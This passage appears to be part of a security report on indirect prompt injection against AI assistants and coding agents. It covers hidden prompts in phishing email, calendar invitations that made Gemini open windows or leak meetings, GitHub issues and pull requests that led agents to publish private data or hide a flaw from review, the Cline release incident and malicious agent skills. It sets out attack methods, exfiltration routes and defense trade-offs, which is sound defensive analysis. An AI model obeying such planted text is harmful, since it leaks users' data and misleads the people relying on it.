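Criminals have begun to try this too. In July 2025, the email security company Barracuda reported in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) that it had found malicious prompts hidden in ordinary-looking emails. On October 7, 2026, it described a campaign whose emails targeted both recipients and their AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

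The sample had the same mailbox in the "From" and "To" lines, so it looked like internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The visible part used an established phishing method, a password-protected attachment with the password in the message. Email scanners struggle to inspect such attachments. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or a stolen login. The hidden part could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that a recipient who had overlooked the message might go back and open it.

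In this attack, the assistant only has to write a misleading summary that the person then acts on, so it needs no tool for sending data. The link checks that OpenAI added after the Zenity case would not prevent this.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarizing assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary could then send money to the attacker.

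Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's report gives no success rate. Criminals' use of such text is weak evidence that it works. Someone already sending a phishing email can add a hidden paragraph with almost no effort, so it could be worth including even if it changed only a handful of summaries. It does carry some risk for the sender, because hidden text gives a filter one more thing to detect.

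Phishers hide text in email on a large scale, but counts of hidden text don't show how often they write instructions for AI assistants. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails containing large amounts of concealed text. That text was harmless filler meant to confuse filters.

Barracuda sells email protection, and some of its advice would require software that detects attacks. It also advises removing hidden elements before an assistant reads a message, which depends less on recognizing an attack. This would have removed the hidden text in both the Zenity document and the October emails, but it would not remove visible instructions. Those can be hard to recognize as an attack because an attacker can word them like routine office business, as in the email that OpenAI described.

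### How Google defends Workspace

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace programs. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalog. A system then generates variants, which Google uses to train and test its defenses.

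Some of the defenses are fixed rules that can clean up links, restrict which tools the assistant may use one after another, or require the user to confirm an action. For example, a rule could stop an assistant that has just read a stranger's email from sending a file without approval. Google can change these rules quickly by editing a configuration, while its classifiers need retraining. The company also trains Gemini to ignore instructions in the material it reads.

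Google measures a defense by running simulated attacks on a standard set of Workspace material with and without the defense. This is a sound design because everything else stays the same. Gavish says that training Gemini reduced the attacks' success rates but does not give the rates. The only percentage in the account, a 75% increase, refers to the generation of test data rather than safety.

The tests also rely on variants of attacks that Google already knows about, so they may overstate protection against new ones. OpenAI similarly reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but it doesn't say how many it has seen. A company can't use these accounts to compare how well the two assistants resist attacks.

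### The cost of ignoring outside mail

The most direct remedy is to exclude mail from outside the organization from the assistant's index. TechRepublic reports that Aim's researchers made a similar argument, that an "underprivileged" email should not be able to interact with privileged data. In the Lisbon example, excluding outside mail would have kept out the stranger's email, but also the hotel invoice the employee needs for the claim. The assistant would also be much less useful to people in sales, recruitment or customer support, who work largely with outside mail.

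The rule would also miss some attacks. A message from a colleague's hijacked mailbox counts as internal, and a stranger's document may too once an employee has saved it to the company's drive. The email that Barracuda analyzed was made to look internal. Sender authentication can expose a forged domain, but not a hijacked account.

Marking outside mail instead of excluding it would keep the invoice available, and the assistant could show the user which parts of an answer came from outsiders. But marking defends against planted instructions only if the model takes the labels into account. Ye and colleagues found that models don't reliably track such labels, and the contest's winner got past Spotlighting in at least half of its levels.

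A company could narrow the exclusion to senders the employee has never written to. The hotel's emails would stay in the index if the employee had answered its booking confirmation, but the stranger's would be left out. An attacker would then have to start a believable correspondence or take over an existing one, which takes much more work than sending one email to 5,000 people. Messages from first-time customers and job applicants would still arrive in the inbox, but the assistant would not see them until someone replied.

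Another compromise is to let the assistant read outside mail but require approval before it sends data anywhere while that mail is in its context. The employee in the example could still get an answer that used the invoice, and the assistant could not send out the bank details without approval. The stranger's email could still add a false instruction to the answer, such as to pay the hotel through a new account. To avoid paying the wrong account, the company would need someone to confirm the change with the hotel first, using contact details it already had.

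## Calendar invitations

Keeping strangers' email out of an assistant's index offers little protection if strangers can still put text on the user's calendar. Many calendar programs add an invitation before the recipient accepts it. The sender writes the title and description, and an assistant may read both when the user asks about the day's schedule.

An invitation also gets into the context more easily than an email, which has to match the user's question better than most other messages do. When a user asks about Tuesday, the assistant usually retrieves every event on that day, and the sender chooses the date. Google's assistant Gemini read the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of all events, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. The attacker's main uncertainty is whether the recipient asks an assistant about their calendar.

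### Calendar spam and Google's settings

Scammers exploited automatic invitations well before assistants could read them. Kaspersky's *Cybercriminals Use Smartphone Calendars to Distribute Scam Offers* (2019) describes a wave of unsolicited Google Calendar notifications in May 2019 designed to get personal information from people. Alsever (2019), in *Calendar Spam Is on the Rise. Here's How to Avoid It*, pointed out that people had learned to distrust email attachments and links, but not calendar invitations. Engadget (2019) reported that Google said in September it was working on the problem but gave no date for a fix.

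Google later added two optional settings. The first, added in December 2021, let users keep events off the calendar until they replied to the invitation, but it was off by default (Google, 2021). The second, described in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (Google, 2022), automatically added invitations only from people in the user's organization, people in their contacts and people they had interacted with before. Anyone else's invitation arrived by email and went on the calendar only if the user accepted it. The default was still to show invitations from everyone, so unlike Microsoft's block on macros, the new setting protected only users who turned it on.

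In August 2026, Google (2026) also announced that blocking someone in Calendar would remove the current event and stop further invitations from that person. This helps against someone who keeps sending invitations, but the text has already arrived by the time the user blocks the sender, and a spammer can open another account.

### What the default is now

Google Workspace organizations still get the "From everyone" setting by default unless an administrator changes it, according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of an August 2026 announcement. Administrators could previously choose only the default, which users could override. They can now also restrict which settings users may choose.

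Sources conflict on which invitation setting is the default for personal accounts. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, which the scheduling company updated in September 2026, describes the known-sender setting as the default. Figueiredo's *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations*, a guide for the scheduling service Zeeg, says that setting is on by default only for some users. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists the three options without naming a default.

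Some users have the stricter setting because their organization chose it. Mount Holyoke College switched its default to known senders in December 2025 (*Manage Google Calendar to block spam*). Brown University announced the same change in March 2026, citing a global increase in calendar phishing (Grossi, 2026, *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*).

Email filters don't reliably protect the calendar. Mount Holyoke College warns that when a calendar is set to add invitations "From everyone", an event appears even if its invitation email went to the spam folder.

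### What invitations made Gemini do

Nassi, Cohen and Yair tested whether a calendar invitation could control Gemini in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). They used their own accounts to test Gemini's web and phone apps and Google Assistant. An attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that would accept the invitation. In most of the demonstrations, the planted text was in an event's title, and the user asked the assistant about upcoming events.

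Some of the attacks only changed what Gemini told the user, making it read out abuse or recommend an investment the attacker had chosen. In another test, Gemini deleted a calendar event. The more serious attacks reached other apps and devices. Gemini opened the windows in an apartment, turned on the boiler, and started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. It also sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android phones.

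The researchers list 14 outcomes, but the evidence for them varies. They say an attacker could build on their email-theft attack to create a worm, which would email itself to the victim's contacts. They rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration to show that disinformation can be saved in Gemini's memory. They don't report how often any of the attacks worked.

They rated the risk of each outcome by combining the harm an attack could do with how practical the attack is, a method adapted from car security.

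| Outcome | Risk at the time | Risk with proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Video streaming, opened windows, stolen emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stolen meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, boiler, lights, revealing the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleted events, a downloaded file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but these ratings give 10 out of 14, or 71%.

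The improvement in the last column reflects the judgment of Nassi and colleagues rather than a test result. They scored practicality from 0 to 3 on six factors, such as the skill and preparation time an attacker needs, and took the average. By their description, most of the attacks scored 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed to count as "very likely". They then assumed that the assistant had several new safeguards, including user confirmation and limits on how one tool can trigger another. They reasoned that an attacker would then need specialist skills, a cluster of powerful computers and months of work, which lowered the average to 1.17, below the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". If the preparation took less than a month, the average would be 1.33, and the worst outcomes would return to high risk.

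Google's fixes partly overlapped with these proposals. After the researchers reported their findings in February 2025, Google required user approval for more kinds of sensitive action, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed a classifier to filter out planted instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations of them, and said the results confirmed that the defenses worked, but gave no success rates. In its statement, Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them on video.

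Requiring the user's approval should help most with the windows and the Zoom call, because the user would see an unexpected request. It doesn't prevent abuse or a bad investment tip, because the assistant can deliver those in its reply alone. Google's listed fixes also don't change whose invitations appear on the calendar.

### Two later flaws

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another way to use an invitation against Gemini. Anyone who could send the victim an invitation could attempt the attack, this time by putting text in the event's description. When the victim asked about their schedule, Gemini summarized their meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new event that the attacker could read, while showing the victim only a harmless answer. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026)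 describes the flaw as already fixed.

The attack got the data out through the calendar itself, which can share events with other people, so it didn't need a link or an image. The link checks that OpenAI and Google introduced wouldn't address it. Asking the user before creating an event that outsiders can see would address it, if the request showed the event's contents. Miggo also argued that filters for suspicious wording are inadequate against such ordinary-sounding requests. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it, but SecurityWeek didn't report what changed.

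The other flaw involved message notifications instead of invitations. *Fake Context Alignment* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the invitation study, spent months looking for a new way to control Gemini after Google had patched the earlier flaws. He found that Gemini would follow text in a notification from WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or another messaging app, so anyone able to message the user could attempt the attack. SecurityWeek lists familiar outcomes: smart home control, Zoom calls, deceptive messages and changes to the assistant's memory.

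Google fixed this flaw in November 2025 by improving its classifier, according to OffSeq's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. The flaw was publicly described in June 2026. It is a small example of displacement, although a researcher, rather than an attacker, moved to the new channel. A stricter calendar setting would not have affected this flaw.

### Real attacks so far

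Researchers have used calendar invitations to control AI assistants in demonstrations, but there appears to be no documented case of a criminal doing so. However, a successful attack could be hard to notice, since the user in Miggo's demonstration received an ordinary reply.

Criminals are sending malicious invitations to people in large numbers. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports that the security company Check Point counted a few thousand such emails a month in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September, and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. The daily rate in early October was about 13 times September's. Another company, Sublime Security, also saw a steep rise but reported only percentages, not counts. Both companies sell email security, and their figures cover only what their own systems detect.

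Many of these invitations lead to a fake Microsoft login page. In one case Sublime described, the link installed a legitimate remote-access program that the attacker had set up to control the computer. The recipient may find the event days later, with no memory of the email, and click the link to see what the meeting is about.

Neither campaign depended on an AI assistant, but the senders already have their targets' addresses and a working method of putting invitations on their calendars. They could add text aimed at assistants, as the phishers in Mascellino's report did in email.

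### Three possible defaults

A calendar could show every invitation, or only those from known senders. It could also show every invitation but withhold the text from the assistant until the user accepts, though Google does not offer this option. The assistant would know that somebody had proposed a meeting at two o'clock, but not what the sender had written.

To compare them using invented numbers, suppose an attacker sends 10,000 invitations and 2,000 of the recipients ask an assistant about the chosen day. The model follows 1% of the planted texts it reads, and each success is worth $50. Under the known-sender rule, 2% of those 2,000 people accept the emailed invitation. If the event is already visible on the calendar, 5% accept it.

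| Default | Texts the assistant reads | Successes | Attacker's return before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every invitation | 2,000 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Show known senders only | 40 | 0.4 | $20 |
| Show all, withhold text until accepted | 100 | 1 | $50 |

An attacker who spent $100 on addresses and accounts would make $900 under the first default and lose money under the other two. One who already had the addresses and used free accounts could still make a small profit under those two. Either restriction would remove at least 95% of the return in this example, but the result depends almost entirely on how readily people accept invitations they don't recognize.

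The known-sender rule has gaps that the table leaves out. The invitation still arrives by email, where an assistant that searches the mailbox may find it. The rule also depends on what counts as a past interaction. Mount Holyoke College's guide mentions earlier emails in one place and accepted invitations in another, and a stranger would find it much harder to meet the accepted-invitation test. The rule offers no protection from people the user knows. Nassi and colleagues give the examples of a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the user is.

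Withholding an invitation's text from the assistant until the user accepts would also protect against known senders, if the calendar applied the rule to everyone. The rule would have to cover the invitation email and every field the sender can fill in. Hiding only the description would have stopped Miggo's attack, but not the ones that used event titles. Users would also have to accept invitations themselves, because an assistant that accepts meetings for them would give itself access to the text.

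Its main weakness is that the event stays on the calendar, where the user can still click the link. Because the documented attacks target people, the known-sender rule is currently the more useful of the two restrictions.

### What first-time senders pay

The best argument for showing every invitation is that it doesn't inconvenience honest strangers. Under the known-sender rule, a recruiter who invites a candidate to an interview can't assume that the event is on the candidate's calendar. The candidate has to notice the email, confirm that they know the sender and then accept. Calendly warns that even someone who books a first appointment through its service may have to confirm it. Calendly, which has an interest in meetings going smoothly, also explains how to turn the restriction off.

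The check is most burdensome for people who constantly deal with strangers. Google automatically adds later invitations from the same sender, so a new client has to pass the check only once, but a recruiter faces it again with every candidate. At Brown, Grossi expected the change to affect mainly staff who manage other people's calendars or often schedule meetings with outsiders. The university suggested that these staff use an email filter to highlight outside invitations, and it let them return to the old setting if they accepted the risk.

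The known-sender setting also has a small privacy drawback. Google warns that it may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues think this warning could discourage people from using the setting.

Withholding the text would cause fewer problems for newcomers. The candidate would see the interview in the calendar as usual, and the assistant would avoid booking anything else at that time. But if the candidate asked for help preparing, the assistant wouldn't know which company the interview was with until the candidate accepted the invitation.

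## Code repositories and software packages

Open-source software projects depend on bug reports and code from strangers, so they can't limit messages to people the maintainers know. Most of these projects keep their files in a public repository, a shared folder that records every change, on a site such as GitHub. A coding agent working on such a project reads what strangers write there, often while it has access to passwords, private code or a command line.

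### What a coding agent reads

On GitHub, people report bugs or request features by opening an issue. They propose a change to the files by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Many projects now use agents to label issues, review pull requests and fix bugs.

| What the agent reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Usually anyone with a GitHub account |
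| Pull requests, including the proposed files | Usually anyone with a GitHub account |
| README (the project's introduction) and instruction files for agents | Maintainers, or someone whose change they merged |
| A package's documentation | Whoever published the package |
| Error messages | Whoever wrote the failing program or a package it uses |

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that attacks through issues and READMEs have different victims. An attack in an issue usually targets the project, because strangers write issues and the maintainers' agents read them. Maintainers write the README, so an attack there reaches visitors' agents.

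Requiring a maintainer's approval protects a project's files but may not protect an agent that reviews a pull request. The review software often downloads the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file the contributor has added. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found that the tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google loaded such a file as trusted guidance before any maintainer had accepted it.

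Most agents receive a page's raw text, so they also see HTML comments, which are notes in the markup that GitHub doesn't display to people.

### A public issue that exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's official connector, which lets an assistant work in a user's GitHub account. The attacker needed only permission to open an issue on one of the user's public repositories. The agent could also read the user's private repositories and write to the public one.

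In the demonstration, the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in the public repository. The model followed instructions in one of them, collected information from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request that anyone could read. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs used demonstration repositories and reported no real victims. By default, the Claude Desktop app asked the user to confirm each tool call, giving them a chance to stop the attack. But Invariant Labs argues that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

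The connector had worked as designed, so Invariant Labs said that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the connector alone. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own security product can enforce. The rule would have blocked the leak, but developers whose work spans several repositories would have to switch sessions.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the connector would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys. This would help if an agent tried to publish a password, but it probably wouldn't stop an agent from publishing a salary, which doesn't have the recognizable format of an access key.

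### Hidden text in a pull request

GitHub Copilot Chat answers questions about code on GitHub's site. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a method that the security researcher Omer Mayraz found in June 2025 for making it leak private code. The attacker opened a pull request, which required permission, and hid instructions in an HTML comment in the description. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions, which could include access to private repositories.

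Mayraz got Copilot to leak the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. In another test, Copilot searched private code for a cloud access key and sent out the result. GitHub blocked images from outside sites to prevent this kind of leak, but Mayraz bypassed this with GitHub's own image service. The flaw in the Superhuman email assistant similarly depended on a trusted Google domain.

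Legit Security reported a demonstration of the CamoLeak flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, with no known victims. GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat entirely, and said it had fixed the flaw as of August 14. Underhill (2025) reported on the flaw in October in *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*.

Turning off images stopped attackers from using them to leak data, but removed a feature some users may have wanted. Mayraz had also made Copilot recommend a malicious package, an attack that doesn't need images.

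### An issue-sorting agent and an unauthorized release

The February 2026 incident involving Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached real users. In December 2025, Cline's developers had added an automated workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on a temporary machine.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the workflow's GitHub access credential (its token) allowed it to read the project's files and edit issues but not to change code.

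However, the workflow shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with a nightly job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker who got the agent to run commands could therefore plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal its publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan tested the first step, getting the agent to run a command, on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt, according to Khan's *Clinejection* (2026).

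Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, sent several more messages, and published the findings on February 9 after receiving no substantive response. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On February 17 someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool.

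That version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program, without asking the user. The version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times in that period, according to Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity. The number of people affected may be lower, because automated systems also download packages.

Cline says the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data. The potential harm was much greater because, as Khan noted, attackers could also have used the exposed credentials to publish updates to Cline's editor extensions, and Cline had recently announced 5 million installs.

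The AI agent's role is likely but unproven. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly job between January 31 and February 3, which suggest that somebody had tampered with the cache. The issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but Khan could not confirm that the attacker used it, and neither account identifies an issue that started the attack.

Cline has since removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run.

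### How often people plant instructions on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026, for hidden text addressed to AI systems. Two AI models sorted the candidates. The researchers removed text that GitHub had copied from projects' templates, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They found 2,281 genuine cases, of which 43 were attacks, or about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

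Two-thirds of the cases of hidden text on GitHub were messages from projects to their own agents, such as a note that one agent had already claimed a task. Hidden text for AI systems is therefore a weaker warning sign on GitHub than on an ordinary web page.

The average also doesn't show how carefully attackers choose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first and last of the four were about 7,300 numbers apart, so the project received attacks at more than a thousand times the average rate.

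Nine of the attacks named the target agent's own tools or output fields, which suggests that the attackers had read the agent's workflow file. In 19 attacks, the attacker wanted passwords or other secrets. In another 16, the attacker wanted the agent to do an unrelated task, but 11 of those came from one account whose owner wanted agents to promote its repositories. In the remaining eight, the attacker tried to change an agent's verdict, such as whether an issue had passed a check.

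On November 10, 2026, 34 of the attacks were still in place. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent searching old issues can still find it.

Attacks in README files were even rarer. The two million most popular repositories contained four, which were two distinct texts that each appeared in a repository and its renamed copy. A sample of 250,000 new repositories contained none. This fits the difference in permissions, since a maintainer normally has to write or merge anything that appears in a README.

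The census covers only hidden text, so it would miss an instruction in a visible issue title, the method Khan tested on Cline's workflow. It also doesn't show whether any real agent followed the hidden instructions. Security researchers may have written some of the attacks, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to check whether a test has worked. Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, a security company.

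### How often coding agents obey

Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks on five models in simulated versions of the jobs the attackers had targeted. The models could request commands, but the software recorded the requests without running the commands.

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
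| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Only the smallest and fastest model complied, and projects are likely to choose this type for sorting every new issue. It complied with half of the attempts to change a verdict, but with only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets.

Claude Opus 5.5 resisted partly by giving no answer in about half of the runs. This protected the project's secrets, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from processing a report would have succeeded. Each model received each attack once, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a success rate of a few percent. The attackers had also written these texts for earlier models and could revise them.

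Instruction files are more dangerous than issue text. Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks against nine models in real GitHub workflows on temporary repositories. Attacks placed in the text of an issue or pull request succeeded at least once against only three models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks that used a pull request to add instruction files worked in both tests against seven of the nine, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and failed in both against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

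In one of these tests, a pull request added code with a security flaw and an instruction file with a rule that reviewers should not report that type of flaw. Claude followed the rule, although it had reported the flaw when the file was absent. A model that has learned to distrust pull request descriptions may still fail this test, because the software presents an outsider's file as the project's own rules.

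The researchers told the companies about the flaws, so some of these attacks may no longer work. The researchers also gave Google's workflow access to secrets during outsiders' pull requests by changing one setting, so an attack on those secrets would work only in projects that use the same setting.

An agent can also run a malicious program without following any written instruction. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted data-stealing scripts in copies of 20 real projects and gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary programming tasks.

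| Job | Runs in which the script stole the test secret |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running tests was also the riskiest job for Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A human developer who ran the poisoned tests would have started the script too, so the figures don't show how much risk the agent adds. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can already change the project's files, which on a well-run project requires a maintainer's mistake or a stolen account. With rules to be careful, the agent gave more warnings, but theft did not clearly fall, partly because some warnings came after the script had run.

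Persistent attackers find weaknesses that a single test misses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates, which combine coding with other kinds of task, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic's own coding tests suggest that newer models can be very resistant to attack. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding from Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacks in that test adapted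 to the model's responses.

### Lookalike and invented package names

Most software reuses packages, bundles of code that other people publish in registries such as npm. Anyone can usually publish a package, and installing one can run its code immediately. Long before coding agents, criminals published packages with names close to those of popular ones and waited for someone to mistype a name. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) studied 174 malicious packages from attacks between 2015 and 2019. About 61% used lookalike names, and the packages were available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them.

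Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

An attacker could register a package under one of these invented names and wait for an agent to install it. Unlike the seller of the fake library promoted through search, the attacker doesn't have to give developers a reason to look for the package, because the model comes up with the name itself. The attack works best if models keep inventing the same name. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

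The study measured mistaken names, not attacks, and the models it tested are now old. An agent can check whether a package exists before installing it. But that check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, so the agent would also need to look at the package's age, publisher and usage history.

### Malicious skills for agents

An agent is supposed to follow the written instructions in a skill, a type of add-on, so a malicious skill doesn't need to disguise its instructions as data. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, required little more than a short file and a GitHub account at least a week old.

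Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign on February 1. Its first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes a later count of 824 to another company, Bitdefender, and says that ClawHub then had more than 10,700 skills, which would put the share at about 8%. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes the 824 as Koi's updated figure.

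The security company Antiy reported the highest count, at least 1,184, and traced these to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, reported the lowest, 76, all confirmed by hand. Its researchers did not have time to check everything their software had flagged, and they counted each republished copy separately. The totals come from different dates and methods and probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

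*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Most of the skills delivered conventional malware that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys. A few instead tried to rewrite the agent's own identity and goals.

These were real criminal attacks, unlike the demonstrations on GitHub's connector and Copilot. The counts measure how many skills the attackers published, not how many people lost data. Download figures are little help in estimating the number of victims, because the attackers inflated downloads and ratings to make their skills appear above legitimate ones.

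### What the remedies cost open-source projects

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defenses on five ordinary reviews and nine attacks that had worked without them.

| Defense | Ordinary reviews that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't store the GitHub token with the downloaded code | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove text files, including instruction files, before the review | 4 | 3 |
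| All three measures above | 4 | 2 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |

Not storing the token takes a one-line change and caused no measured loss of usefulness. Each of the other measures prevented one of the five reviews, such as one that needed a command line. Five reviews give only a rough idea of how much usefulness a project would lose.

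Limiting the agent to comments did not stop the original attacks, such as hiding a flaw from the reviewer, but it did prevent the agent from merging the flawed code itself. A maintainer who checked the change independently could therefore still catch the flaw.

A read-only token prevents an agent from inserting code directly, and it has little drawback when the agent only labels issues. It isn't enough, though, if the agent can run commands and shares resources with a more privileged job. Cline's agent could not push code, but it could reach the shared cache. Fully separating the jobs can slow builds and gives volunteers extra configuration to maintain.

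GitHub can hold automated jobs on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them. The approval requirement wouldn't stop an agent that runs whenever somebody opens an issue, and 39 of the 43 attacks in the census were in issues. A maintainer can also expose the agent by approving a job without noticing a hidden instruction. Honest newcomers wait longer for feedback, and maintainers have another queue to check.

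Account age is a poor substitute for approval. Of the 35 attacks whose authors still had accounts, only two came from accounts less than a month old, and the median account age was 2.8 years.

Removing only outsiders' hidden text would burden newcomers less. In the replay test, none of the five models followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. But removing every HTML comment would also break the messages that projects leave for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author. They advise projects to check who wrote such messages, because anyone who can comment can imitate them. Ten projects used hidden messages to record things like approvals or skipped checks, but the researchers found no attack that copied a project's real format.

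Some package managers can refuse any version published in the last day or week. A one-day wait would have kept out the unauthorized Cline release, which Cline withdrew after eight hours. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it about 14 minutes after publication, so automated checks can find some bad releases even if most users are waiting to install them. A short wait would have given little protection against the older lookalike packages that went unreported for months.

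The wait also delays urgent security fixes unless users exempt them. For an open-source project, more people then run a version with a known flaw, and maintainers get more bug reports about problems they have already fixed.

ClawHub's one-week minimum age applied to accounts rather than skills, so attackers could create accounts in advance and then publish freely. Limiting how many skills each new account can publish would hinder them more. The attackers' 1,184 skills came from twelve accounts, or about 99 each. With a limit of five per account, they would have needed 237 accounts. Few honest newcomers would have more than five skills to publish at once.

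Cline's new releases come with a signed record of the code and workflow run that produced them, which users can check. Publishing them doesn't require a permanent npm token that an attacker could steal. As with email authentication, a valid signature isn't proof that the publisher is honest. An attacker who tampered with the publishing job might even get a valid record for a malicious release. To sign releases this way, volunteers who publish from their own computers would have to move to an automated service and learn to maintain it, which is harder for a one-person project than for a company like Cline.

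## Which design choices raise an attacker's costs

Delivery channels differ in who can write to them, how much effort or money an attacker needs to place text there, and how much the user has to do before an agent reads it.

| Channel | Who can write | Price of placement | What decides selection | What the user does | Evidence of real attacks on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone with a site | A few dollars for a domain | Search ranking and fit with the query | Gives the agent a task | Planted text is rare but real; successes unconfirmed |
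| Reviews and comments | Account holders, or only buyers on some sites | Nothing, or the price of a purchase | Whether the agent opens the page, and how the site sorts posts | Asks about the product or thread | Demonstrations; fake reviews aimed at people are common |
| Product listings | Sellers | A seller account | The shop's search ranking | Asks for a product | Experiments with stored pages |
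| Advertisements | Advertisers | As little as 19 cents per 1,000 views | An automatic auction | Sends a browsing agent to the page | Experiments; malicious ads aimed at people are common |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Any site owner | Almost nothing | The user's click | Clicks the button | 31 companies tried it; effects unmeasured |
| Email | Anyone with the address | Almost nothing | Similarity to the user's question | Asks a related question | Phishing emails with text for assistants; successes unconfirmed |
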